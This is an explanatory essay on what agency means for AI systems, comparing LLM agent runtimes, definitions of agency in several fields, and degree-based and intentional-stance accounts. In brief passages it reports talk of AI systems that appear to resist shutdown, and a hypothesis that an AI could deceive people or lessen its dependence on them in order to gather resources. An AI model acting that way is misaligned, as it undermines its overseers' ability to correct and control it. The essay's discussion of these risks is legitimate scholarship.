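# What agency means in AI systems, and how it differs from agency in humans and animals

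## What is being said when an AI system is called an agent

In the software industry, "AI agent" now means a program that takes a task in ordinary language and carries it out over many steps, calling on other programs as it goes. The word "agent" is much older than these products, and its meaning varies by field. Philosophers use it for someone who acts on purpose, lawyers and economists for someone who acts on another's behalf, and some biologists for any organism that acts to keep itself alive. Computer scientists use it more loosely than any of these groups. In May 2026 IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium, brought philosophers and AI researchers together in Montreal, and the philosopher Daniel Weinstock opened the day by asking whether the two groups mean the same thing by "agency". *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) records the answers of eleven panellists, who disagreed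 with one another, in some cases about whether the question was a good one.

### One purchase, step by step

In January 2026 Mastercard (2026) announced that an AI agent had bought cinema tickets from the Australian chain Event Cinemas, using a Commonwealth Bank debit card with the cardholder's consent. According to the Business Council of Australia, the agent chose the best option for the customer's preferences and budget and paid for it. The system ran on Matilda, a large language model (LLM) from the firm Maincode. An LLM is a neural network that has learned to predict text. It produces text, so it cannot open a website or charge a card by itself.

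Mastercard's announcement gives the outcome and not the steps. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, have both described the loop that drives their coding agents, and a ticket purchase on the same pattern would go roughly like this:

1. **The goal arrives as text.** The user types a request for two seats at the seven o'clock showing on Friday, for no more than $50 in all.
2. **The runtime builds a prompt.** The runtime is the ordinary software around the model; engineers also call it a harness or scaffold. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains what OpenAI's runtime puts in: general instructions, a description of each tool, a note on permissions, some facts about the local environment and, last of all, the user's own words. A tool is any program the model can call to get information or change something outside itself. A ticket agent might have three, for searching showtimes,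 reserving seats and paying.
3. **The model proposes a tool call.** It generates either a message for the user or a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a search for Friday at seven. So far nothing has happened at the cinema.
4. **The runtime executes the call,** provided the permissions allow it.
5. **The result returns.** The runtime adds the list of free seats and prices to the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model, which now generates a request to reserve two of them and, on the next pass, a request to pay.
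6. **The cycle ends when a stopping rule is met.** Usually the model produces a message with no tool call in it, such as "Your seats are booked". The runtime can also cut the run short when it reaches a cap on the number of passes or on the cost of running the model.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example of the same cycle in its documentation. A user asks Claude to fix some failing software tests. On the first pass, Claude has the tests run and gets back three failures. On the second, it reads two files. On the third, it edits one of them and has the tests run again. On the fourth, it reports success without calling a tool, which ends the run. With a cap of two passes, the runtime would have stopped before the edit.

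Such a run depends heavily on software outside the model. In OpenAI's Codex, each request to the model is self-contained, so the runtime resends the entire conversation each time. When the conversation grows too long for the model's input limit, the runtime replaces the history with something shorter. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in this kind of shortening, so on a long enough errand the $50 limit could be lost too. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) says the runtime also determines which tools exist, what counts as success, when to halt, and how to recover from an error. The paper adds that the same model can be reliable in one runtime and surprisingly unstable in another.

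So Matilda on its own is not an LLM agent. The term refers to a model connected to a runtime and tools that turn its text into actions. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) emphasizes the loop, because a system without one answers once and stops, which makes it "a generator, not an agent". He also requires tools, some management of what enters the model's input, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. This is a good engineering definition because it specifies what a programmer has to build, but it leaves open whether the resulting system does anything on purpose.

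### Three senses of "agent"

The standard computer-science definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, counts something as an agent if we can regard it as sensing its surroundings and using effectors, such as limbs or motors, to act on them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes it first among seven definitions. This definition is broad. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, a chapter of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, gives examples of agents ranging from "a simple thermostat" to teams of robots to society itself.

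The breadth is deliberate. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig call the notion "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. They point out that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when it perceives "2 + 2 =", but that nobody would learn much by doing so. Our ticket buyer is also an agent in this sense, with seat lists as its percepts and tool calls as its actions, but we learn almost nothing about it by calling it one.

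Later definitions in computer science require more, but those that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect differ on whether the goals must be the system's own. Michael Wooldridge (1999) describes systems that act autonomously to meet "their design objectives", while Stan Franklin and Art Graesser (1997) describe a system in pursuit of "its own agenda". The ticket buyer fits Wooldridge's definition, but it's less clear that it has its own agenda, since it is looking at Friday's showings only because somebody typed a request.

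In philosophy, the most familiar sense of "agent" is someone who acts intentionally. On this account, when a person reaches for a cup because she wants coffee and believes there is coffee in it, her desire and belief cause her to reach. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that philosophers also have rival accounts. Some count spontaneous acts, such as jumping up to dance when the music starts, as full cases of agency even without a prior intention. Others look for the ability to reflect on one's own desires and govern them. On the intentional account, calling the ticket buyer an agent implies that something in it wants the tickets and believes that the film starts at seven. This is a substantial claim, and the loop described above does not establish it.

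In the legal and economic sense, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, as a lawyer does for a client or company directors do for shareholders. The main questions are how far the agent's authority extends and whether the agent is loyal, and the agent's mental states matter little. The ticket buyer does an agent's work in this sense because it spends the cardholder's money on the cardholder's instructions. That does not settle whether a court would treat a program as an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer agency law as a framework for analysing AI agents, without claiming that it already applies to them.

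The senses come apart over quite ordinary cases:

| Case | Perceives and acts on an environment | Acts intentionally | Acts for a principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat | Yes | No, on most accounts | No |
| A woman buying herself a ticket | Yes | Yes | No |
| An assistant buying a ticket for his employer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An LLM agent buying a ticket for a cardholder | Yes | Disputed | Yes in function; its standing in law is a separate question |

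A company that advertises an "AI agent" usually means the first column and some of the last, but a customer may well take it to mean the middle one.

### Agency, and two kinds of autonomy

All three senses rest on a difference between acting and merely having effects. A grain of sand drifting in a current and a sponge larva swimming towards the light may follow similar paths. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) call the larva a very modest kind of agent, because its movements are organised around getting something done, but they don't consider the sand an agent at all. An agent, then, is a system to which we can attribute actions and not only effects, and agency is the capacity that makes it an agent. There is disagreement about what that capacity consists of.

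Autonomy is a separate concept, and the word covers two things that people often confuse. Operational autonomy is how far a system works without human involvement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use this sense when they define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Autonomy of ends is setting or endorsing one's own goals, as opposed to choosing the means to goals that somebody else has set.

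A software agent can have high operational autonomy and almost no autonomy of ends, as a payment standard shows. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by software agents, has two modes. In "Human Present" mode, the user sees the finished order and approves it. In "Human Not Present" mode, also labeled "Autonomous", the user approves only a set of constraints in advance, such as an instruction to buy certain tickets when they go on sale. The shopping agent waits, assembles an order and signs it with its own cryptographic key, and the merchant's software checks the order against the constraints. Operational autonomy is high in this mode because no human is involved at the moment of purchase. Autonomy of ends is close to nil in both modes because the goal is the user's, and the agent has no part in choosing it.

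A person can also have plenty of autonomy of ends but very little operational autonomy, as when a learner driver picks the destination while her instructor dictates every turn.

Present AI systems cluster at the concert-ticket end. Chai and Railton observe that humans mostly set these systems' goals, leaving the systems free to choose sub-goals and plans. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher on the Montreal symposium's first panel, doubted that this is agency in the philosophical sense, which he argued includes pursuing one's own ends. Jeff Sebo, on the same panel, warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, whose goals also come partly from biology and upbringing. Sebo's warning is fair, but a person can come to reject a goal that her upbringing gave her, and it would take evidence to show that an LLM agent can do anything comparable.

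When sellers and regulators talk about autonomy, they generally mean operational autonomy. For example, the Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported that, from 20 February 2026, eBay would bar bots that try to place orders "without human review". The rule concerns who checks the order, so it would apply whether or not the system had convictions of its own.

### Four views, and what depends on them

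Four views of what agency requires have serious defenders. The first holds that agency is a set of capacities, such as representing the world, planning and learning, that systems have to different degrees. The second holds that something is an agent if the best way to predict its behaviour is to assume that it has goals and pursues them sensibly. This view goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such an entity an "intentional system", as Gini (2017) explains in her lecture notes on AI. The third holds that an agent must really have beliefs, desires and intentions, and that its behaviour must come from them. The fourth and most demanding view reserves agency for beings that maintain themselves, and for which things can therefore go well or badly.

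Each view had a supporter, or at least a sympathiser, in Montreal. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, treated agency as a matter of degree and listed long-term planning and flexible behaviour among its indicators. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher of mind, said that LLMs are not agents in any meaningful sense, because they reproduce patterns in text and have no beliefs or desires. Xabier Barandiaran, who studies agency in living things, proposed that we think of current AI as intelligence without agency. The predictive view came up in an exchange about systems that appear to resist being shut down. Some participants thought that such behaviour might be a sign of emerging agency, and others replied that behaviour alone cannot justify attributing desires. All of them were considering much the same evidence but disagreed about what it could show.

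Whether to call an AI system an agent is partly a dispute about a word, but people draw practical conclusions from the word, including what they expect the system to do next. Anthropic reports that when a runtime refuses a tool call, Claude typically tries a different approach or says that it could not proceed. Someone who thinks of the system as pursuing a goal will expect the second attempt and think about where it might lead, while someone who pictures a script that halts at the first error will not expect another attempt.

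Responsibility is another case. To help establish who is accountable when an agent's purchase turns out to be fraudulent or mistaken, AP2 uses signed authorisations and receipts that show what the user and each of the other parties saw. This can work well without a theory of agency, because the candidates for responsibility are the people and firms around the system. Anyone who proposes to hold the system itself responsible needs such a theory. Sebo tied that kind of responsibility to richer forms of agency, those that involve beliefs and desires or the ability to revise them in light of reasons.

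He tied moral standing (whether a system's interests count for their own sake) to the same richer forms. Hattiangadi worried that people will treat LLMs as agents when they aren't, and trust them accordingly. Alexis Morin-Martel, a philosopher who works on trust, described the opposite danger, that people who can no longer tell humans from machines may start to suspect everyone they talk to online and treat real people as objects to manage or ignore.

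For safety, the less demanding notions may be enough. Maharaj argued that the forms of agency that matter in many safety and governance settings do not require consciousness. Chai and Railton's point about driverless cars suggests why. A car that must avoid a crash in a fraction of a second cannot wait for a human, so giving it more autonomy reduces human oversight, whether or not the car wants anything. AP2's designers similarly treat the shopping agent as "a potential attacker" and require ordinary deterministic code to check what it submits. Yet the Montreal participants could not even agree on whether the vocabulary of agency helps here. Some thought that it conveys the dangers of advanced AI, and others that it draws attention away from more immediate problems, such as how institutions deploy these systems and how people come to rely on them.

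## The view that agency is a set of capacities held in degrees

According to Facal, Jeff Sebo advised people in Montreal to ask which capacities an AI system has, and which of those matter for the question at hand, rather than whether it is "really" an agent. On the same panel, Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for what it does), thought that current AI systems have some dimensions of agency in a limited sense, and that treating agency as all-or-nothing is a mistake.

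The main argument for this view is that a yes-or-no answer leaves out most of what we want to know. Saying that a sponge larva and a coding agent are both agents doesn't tell us that only the coding agent can plan a long job and only the larva can find itself a place to live. Saying that neither is an agent ignores the difference between the larva and a drifting grain of sand. Dung makes the point more generally in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. If agency has no degrees, and either only humans have it or nearly all animals and AI systems do, then we can't use the concept to describe differences among animals or among AI systems.

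AI strengthens the argument because capacities that occur together in living things can occur separately in machines. Even a bacterium seeks out some conditions, moves under its own power and affects its surroundings. As Dung concedes, these three capacities therefore don't help much in telling animals apart, but they are very useful for distinguishing between machines. Unlike any animal, a chatbot can draft a year's plan for a business yet do nothing until somebody types to it.

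A machine's capacities can also change quickly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model may have very different profiles depending on where it runs and which tools engineers attach to it. Anyone who treats agency as a yes-or-no property has to say which added tool made the system an agent.

### The main lists and what they are for

People who think agency comes in degrees disagree about what to measure. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. The philosopher Dung proposes five dimensions of agency, and three other accounts divide it in other ways.

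| Account | What it measures | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning | Anticipating harm from algorithms |
| Dung | Goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, intentionality | Comparing AI systems with animals and humans |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Matching oversight to the system |
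| Chai and Railton | Representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, autonomy | Explaining how agency and intelligence develop together |
| Sebo | Three levels: minimal, intentional and rational agency | Sorting out which moral questions arise |

Much of the difference between these accounts comes from their purposes. Chan and colleagues wanted to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do, so their list starts with underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how. Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers and writes up the results. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and the person no longer decides which papers are relevant. Underspecification therefore measures how much humans have handed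 over to the system. This suits algorithms, to which Chan and colleagues expressly limit their account, but it makes much less sense for a rat, because nobody gives a rat instructions.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include generality, the range of tasks and domains a system can handle, because they were thinking about governance. A regulator has good reason to care about range, since a general system could displace more kinds of worker and spread a fault across more sectors. It's harder to see why range should make something more of an agent. The Go-playing program AlphaGo gets their lowest nonzero score for generality, but we wouldn't call a heart surgeon less of an agent than a family doctor just because the surgeon treats a narrower range of conditions.

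Chai and Railton focus on how a system works internally. They think their seven capacities form a "functional kind", meaning that the capacities do a job together. A system represents its surroundings and the things it could do, attaches an expected value to each option and picks one. It then compares the result with what it expected and revises its expectations where the two differ. The system therefore also learns by acting, which is why Chai and Railton think intelligence and agency had to evolve together.

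Sebo divides agency into three levels. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on these and revise them in light of reasons. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) has a similar scale of intentional, reflective and rational agency, and attaches moral consequences to each level: intentional agents may have a welfare of their own, and rational agents that can communicate may be able to make social contracts. Such scales are easy to use in ethical arguments, but they assume that an agent with the higher capacities also has the lower ones. A chatbot that discusses its reasons fluently but never starts anything by itself does not clearly fit any level.

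Even when the lists share a word, its meaning may differ. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel understand autonomy as acting without external direction, while Dung also requires a highly autonomous system to learn, because otherwise its designer still largely controls what it does. Chan and colleagues leave autonomy off their list because they think it conflates several things. They say many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency.

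### Which components does an agent need?

Descriptions of AI agents usually mention goal pursuit, decision-making, tool use and interaction with an environment. Some of these may be conditions for being an agent, while others may only extend what an agent can do.

A system pursues a goal, in the minimal sense, if it tends toward a certain state in many different situations and restores that state when something disturbs it. Dung follows Dennett in requiring no deeper mental state, provided that ascribing the goal helps someone predict, understand or control the system's behaviour. A bacterium that reliably avoids harmful stimuli meets this standard, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't persistently seek any particular state, and saying that it "wants to get the sum right" doesn't help anyone predict what it will display.

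The demanding form is what psychologists call goal-directed control. Here the system represents how good each outcome would be, separately represents which actions lead to which outcomes, and combines the two. The expected value of an action *a* is

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and V(*o*) is the outcome's value. The system picks the action with the highest total. Under habitual control, by contrast, it has learned a value for each action in each situation and never represents what the action will bring about. Suppose that the food at the end of a maze has gone bad. A system that does the sum can lower V(food) and stay where it is, while a purely habitual one will keep running the maze until enough bad meals have worn the habit down.

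Agency does seem to require some pursuit of goals. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders left goals out in 2004 when they proposed interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as the criteria for an artificial agent. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out the omission and add goals to the criteria. Dung imagines a robot that chooses all its movements at random. It starts moving by itself and may affect its surroundings, but he concludes that it is not an agent because its movements serve no purpose. This example doesn't quite refute Floridi and Sanders, who also require agents to adapt. But a system that refines its behaviour with experience has to refine it towards something, so adaptability appears to require a goal. The demanding form of goal pursuit can't be necessary, because a commuter who drives home out of habit isn't pursuing a goal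 in that sense but is still an agent.

At its simplest, decision-making is selecting one of several behaviours according to circumstances, which a grain of sand cannot do. Chai and Railton describe a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room, checks the dust from time to time and switches itself on or off. More demanding forms compare whole sequences of actions by their outcomes, as AlphaGo does when it simulates the rest of a game. Selection alone doesn't make something an agent. An image classifier selects one label out of thousands, but people don't usually consider it an agent because it only predicts and categorises. Anything that pursues a goal must be able to do at least two things, or it could not respond to a disturbance, so an agent with a goal has at least minimal decision-making. Deliberation is an extension of this minimal capacity, and the sponge larva does without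 it.

Tool use is the clearest case of a capacity that only extends what an agent can do. A minimal example is a chatbot that passes its sums to a calculator program. More demanding forms involve choosing among many tools, combining them, or making new ones. Coding agents such as Claude Code, which Chai and Railton give as an example, work with terminals, websites and other software. AlphaGo has no tools, and neither do most animals, which hunt and flee using only their bodies. A crow does not become an agent by picking up a stick. Being used as a tool does not make something an agent either, since the calculator program has no goals.

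Engineers still have a reason to include tools in their definitions, because without tools a human has to carry out whatever a language model recommends. Tools serve an LLM agent as limbs serve an animal. The definition needs to include some way of affecting the world, and language models happen to get one through tools.

The remaining capacity is interaction with an environment, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy and score from 0 to 5. The score depends on how much a system can change within its environment, and on whether that environment is simulated, reached only through humans, or physical. A camera that only records a street would score 0. AlphaGo gets a 1 because it can affect only a Go board. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools a 3, and Waymo's driverless car a 4. Dung, by contrast, gives a language model without tools no efficacy. All three agree on the facts,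 but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count influence that passes through people, while Dung counts only what a system does without their help.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something unable to influence any environment is not an agent. Dung discusses a possible counterexample, people with locked-in syndrome who can communicate only with their eyes. On his account they lack efficacy, but they score high on everything else and are agents. He is surely right that they are agents, so direct influence can't be necessary. But someone who blinks out a letter still affects the world through whoever writes it down. An agent seems to need a goal, more than one way to act on it, and some way to affect the world, even if only through other people.

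### Six systems compared

Dung's five dimensions are goal-directedness, efficacy, autonomy, planning and intentionality. A system has minimal autonomy if it can set itself in motion, and high autonomy if it also learns enough to develop behaviours and goals that its designer didn't intentionally give it. Minimal planning requires having learned that an outcome can be worth having for what it makes possible later, so hard-wired sequences don't count. For intentionality, Dung considers it enough that a system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, endorsing some and revising others. He leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways to qualify.

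Dung comments on bacteria, mammals, humans and plain language models. He doesn't discuss the thermostat or the coding agent, so their rows apply his criteria to new examples.

| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Minimal at most: it restores one temperature in one way | Minimal: it switches unprompted but learns nothing | High: it changes the room without help | None: it has learned nothing about means and ends | None: it has no beliefs to reflect on |
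| Bacterium | Minimal: it reliably avoids harmful conditions | Minimal: it moves itself | High, on a tiny scale: it needs nobody's help | None: there is no sign that it learns means to later ends | None: nothing suggests that it reflects |
| Rat | High: it works less for a food it has come to dislike | High: it learns and acquires new preferences | High: it acts physically without help | Minimal or more: it learns that one thing leads to another | Doubtful: it may have beliefs, but reflecting on reasons is harder to credit |
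| Chatbot without tools | Minimal: "it is trying to answer the question" predicts its output well | None: it waits for a prompt | None: a human must act on its text | Minimal: it can lay out steps, but cannot carry them out | Disputed: it gives and revises reasons in words, which may or may not express beliefs |
| Coding agent | Minimal, perhaps high: it changes course when a test fails | Partial: someone sets the task, and it then runs by itself | Low or higher, depending on supervision: it edits files and runs programs | Considerable: it carries out many steps that depend on one another | Disputed, as for the chatbot: adding tools adds no beliefs |
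| Adult human | High: she can weigh one outcome against another | High: she learns and forms new goals | High, unless paralysis prevents it | High: she can save for a pension | High: she can examine her own reasons and reject them |

Dung considers one system to have more agency overall than another only when it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. A coding agent has more agency than a chatbot by this test, and a human has more than a rat. The rat and the coding agent can't be ranked overall, because the rat has more autonomy and the coding agent plans further ahead.

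There's also no overall answer to whether the thermostat or the chatbot is more of an agent, which is more surprising. The thermostat scores higher on autonomy and efficacy, and the chatbot on planning. The result suggests that it's a mistake to ask which is more of an agent overall, not that the scheme is absurd. But it also exposes a weakness in Dung's efficacy scale, which measures how little help a system needs but doesn't measure how much it can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix has a similar problem. Read literally, it would give a thermostat a 3, for limited effects in a physical environment, which is the same score they give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

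The coding agent's entry for efficacy is vague partly because the agent doesn't fit Dung's categories. He distinguishes the virtual worlds of video games, where efficacy is low, from the physical world, where it can be high. Making a payment or deleting a customer database fits neither category but has real consequences.

The chatbot's row is close to what Dung wrote when ChatGPT was new. He said that ChatGPT starts acting only once someone prompts it, and that language models lack even minimal efficacy, at least without augmentation. These statements no longer describe the field well. In their July 2026 update, Chai and Railton count coding and web agents among the most commercially mature forms of agentic AI, already at work in software engineering and business. Such systems change files and send requests without a human having to transfer their output. The point about prompts mostly holds,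 since a person still usually types the request, but a shopping agent in AP2's "Human Not Present" mode needs no prompt at the moment of purchase.

Dung's framework can accommodate the newer systems by giving them different scores, but a reassurance he drew from the old scores applies less well to them. Dung argued that if a system relies on humans to affect the world, people who notice it acting against their interests can stop helping, which makes it hard for the system to accumulate resources without their knowledge. He added that it might still deceive people or find ways to become less dependent on them. But a coding agent with its own network access doesn't depend on people in this way to begin with.

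### Objections

Critics can fairly object that the view counts trivial things as agents. The thermostat has three entries above zero, and Chai and Railton allow that a motion-sensitive light switch has the most basic dimension of agency, a disposition to give one of a fixed set of responses to a stimulus. Their only qualification is that we don't think of the switch as having much agency. If even a light switch is an agent to a slight degree, it is unclear what we learn by calling something an agent.

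How serious this is depends on where the scale starts. The sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, whose work *Extended Creativity* (2025) applies to AI, start with "causal agency", the basic capacity to produce effects. By that standard, the grain of sand would count as an agent. Dung's notion is also broad, but it starts with goals and so excludes the sand, the calculator and the randomly moving robot. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny the larva or the vacuum cleaner some agency, as long as we attend to how limited their profiles are. This answer works well for researchers, who can report the whole profile, but less well for the public, who mostly hear just the word "agent". In Montreal, Cossette-Lefebvre worried that calling AI systems agents encourages people to think of the systems as human and confuses people about responsibility and trust. Chan and colleagues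 share some of this concern, and insist that attributing agency to a system does not shift responsibility away from the humans who built it.

Another objection is that law and ethics need thresholds, which a five-dimensional profile doesn't supply. This isn't much of a problem for regulation, because legislators often draw lines on continuous scales, as they do with speed limits. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, used a notion of this kind to decide which systems to include. A system had to meet every agency criterion, at least one impact criterion and every practicality criterion. One agency criterion was the ability to pursue a high-level objective, such as making money, by breaking it into subgoals and planning over the long term. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attach different duties to different levels. A system that can perform only one automated task might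 need periodic review, while a highly autonomous one might need continuous monitoring and a way for humans to override it.

A threshold for moral status is harder to set than one for classification. We can classify systems in whatever way is useful, but whether we can wrong a being doesn't depend on what is useful to us. Dung thinks that minimal goal-directedness is necessary for any moral status based on agency but not sufficient, because a system can have goals that don't matter to it. He tentatively suggests that a being's interests might start to count once it can reflect on them and endorse them. This leaves the threshold unsettled, but it shifts the dispute from who is "really" an agent to who has a particular capacity, which researchers have some idea how to look for.

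The most serious of the common objections is that authors seem to choose dimensions to suit their own projects, so how much agency a system is said to have may depend on the author's purpose. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence as a starting point for regulators. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), which concerns AI agents that influence one another, adds a social dimension to the computational one. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, asks to whom we should attribute an AI system's actions. He therefore classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which yields eight combinations but no measure of planning.

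Dung can accept this, because he offers his account either as a description of what agency is or as a useful instrument, and he means his arguments to work on both readings. Goals and some kind of independence recur across the lists, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the authors read one another. Dung took his definition of planning from Chan and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite both. The agreement is still some evidence, since goals and independence were already part of an older definition, described in *Active Inference* (2026), on which an agent is software with autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. Chai and Railton have the more promising answer. If their seven capacities form a working whole, removing one from a system should make the others less effective, and researchers could test this.

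None of these replies will persuade someone who thinks the scale measures the wrong thing. Dung assumes from the start that artificial systems could be agents, because an account that ruled them out could not describe how they differ. A philosopher who believes agency requires real beliefs, or a life to maintain, can accept every reason in the table and still deny that the coding agent's row describes an agent. Giving the system more planning ability wouldn't change her mind. To answer her, Dung would have to defend the bottom of his scale, where a system counts as having a goal because it is useful to say that it has one.

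## The view that an agent is whatever is best predicted by its goals

The idea that a system has a goal when it is useful to say so comes from Daniel Dennett, though he meant something stricter than this suggests. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) begins with a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. She can trace the electrical signals through the machine and apply the laws of physics, which Dennett calls the physical stance. She can follow the program's instructions, assuming that nothing breaks, which is the design stance. Or she can suppose that the computer is trying to win and knows where the pieces are, work out its best move, and expect it to play that move. This is the intentional stance, and an intentional system is anything whose behaviour people can predict by taking this stance.

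In 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for their designers to predict from the code. A player who refused to treat such a program as trying to win would probably lose to it.

Dennett (1981) describes the procedure in *True Believers*. We treat the thing as rational, work out what it should believe in its situation and what it should want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict which way it will go without knowing about its brain or its training.

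One worry is that the procedure works on everything. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. We could say it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett answers that we already knew it would, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The stance has to give us predictions that we didn't already have.

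### Patterns that are there whether or not anyone looks

Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. He imagined Martians who could predict everything we do from the motions of our particles, and so would not need the intentional stance. If an agent is whatever is best predicted by its goals, it seems that we are agents to one another but not to the Martians, and that our agency depends on who is predicting us.

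Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a fact about the world. They could predict the exact motion of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other motions, by him or by other brokers, would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see what these motions have in common. Dennett says we are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it succeeds is "perfectly objective". This is a stronger claim than he made in 1971, when he said that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it.

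*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a test for whether a pattern is real. Dennett prints images of 900 black or white dots, made by a program that lays down ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, and then adds random errors. Describing such an image dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, stating the rule and listing the exceptions gives a much shorter description. For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

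He then applies the test to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells, or we could work out its best move and predict that. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly, but it takes far less work. I find this the best of Dennett's examples because we know all of the grid's physics and can still find a chess player in it.

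Dennett accepts that the thermostat qualifies too, as a "degenerate" case with perhaps half a dozen beliefs. He imagines giving it more ways to learn that the room is cold and more ways to respond, such as buying its own fuel, and sees no single point at which it begins to represent the world. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggested excluding thermostats by speaking of beliefs and wants only when doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Good chess moves meet this condition because they share little besides being good for the player, whereas the same simple mechanism already explains every time a thermostat switches on or off.

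### Goal-seeker or mechanism?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They consider a system that receives inputs and produces outputs, and compare two families of hypotheses about it. A device follows some rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An agent has a goal and does what best promotes it, apart from a certain rate of errors. If we start out undecided between the two, Bayes' rule gives

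P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent hypotheses, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and *D* is the same average for the devices. The calculation needs a good deal of input: a boundary around the system, a record of what went in and out, a model of its environment, a list of possible goals, a class of possible mechanisms, and prior weights for all of them.

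Orseau and colleagues applied this view to a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses were rules that chose the next move from the last move and whatever lay directly ahead. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent hypothesis by about 940 to 1. The odds for the agent hypothesis rose to nearly 100,000 to 1 when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon only 36 steps away, because a simple reactive rule would have had great trouble getting there at all.

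The method also explains why people disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. The mechanical description, "if the temperature is too low, start heating," is about as simple as the goal-based one, "keep the temperature near the setting," so neither has much of an advantage.

Suppose a robot passes through a maze with eight junctions, each with four choices, and always takes the one leading to the exit. If it chose at random, the probability of this path would be (1/4)^8, or 1 in 65,536. If it were heading for one of 25 places in the maze, each equally likely to be its goal, and picked the right turn 85% of the time, the probability would be about 0.85^8/25, or 0.011. Assuming a goal therefore makes the path about 700 times more probable.

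Random choice is a weak alternative hypothesis, however. The robot might be playing back a recorded route, which could be any of the 4^8 possible routes with equal probability. This hypothesis predicts the first run no better than random choice does. But if the robot keeps repeating that run, the recording hypothesis predicts every repetition with certainty, while a navigator that errs 15% of the time should eventually make a mistake.

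| Identical runs so far | Random choice | Goal-seeker, right 85% of the time | Recorded route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000015 | 0.011 | 0.000015 |
| 6 | about 10^-29 | 0.000016 | 0.000015 |
| 7 | about 10^-34 | 0.000004 | 0.000015 |

With the error rate fixed at 15%, the recording hypothesis overtakes the goal-seeker hypothesis on the seventh run. Orseau and colleagues average over all error rates in their basic formula, and if we do the same here, the recording hypothesis needs 328 runs to get ahead. It never catches up with the hypothesis that the robot is a goal-seeker that makes no mistakes, so we can't use more runs of the same kind to determine whether the robot is navigating flawlessly or replaying a recording.

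### Moving the exit

Moving the exit would show whether the robot is seeking it or following a tape. The tape will lead the robot to where the exit used to be, while a robot that seeks the exit will take a different route. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, if its actions had different effects. The definition concerns what the system would do under changed conditions, so even a perfect record of its past behavior may not be enough to tell whether it is an agent.

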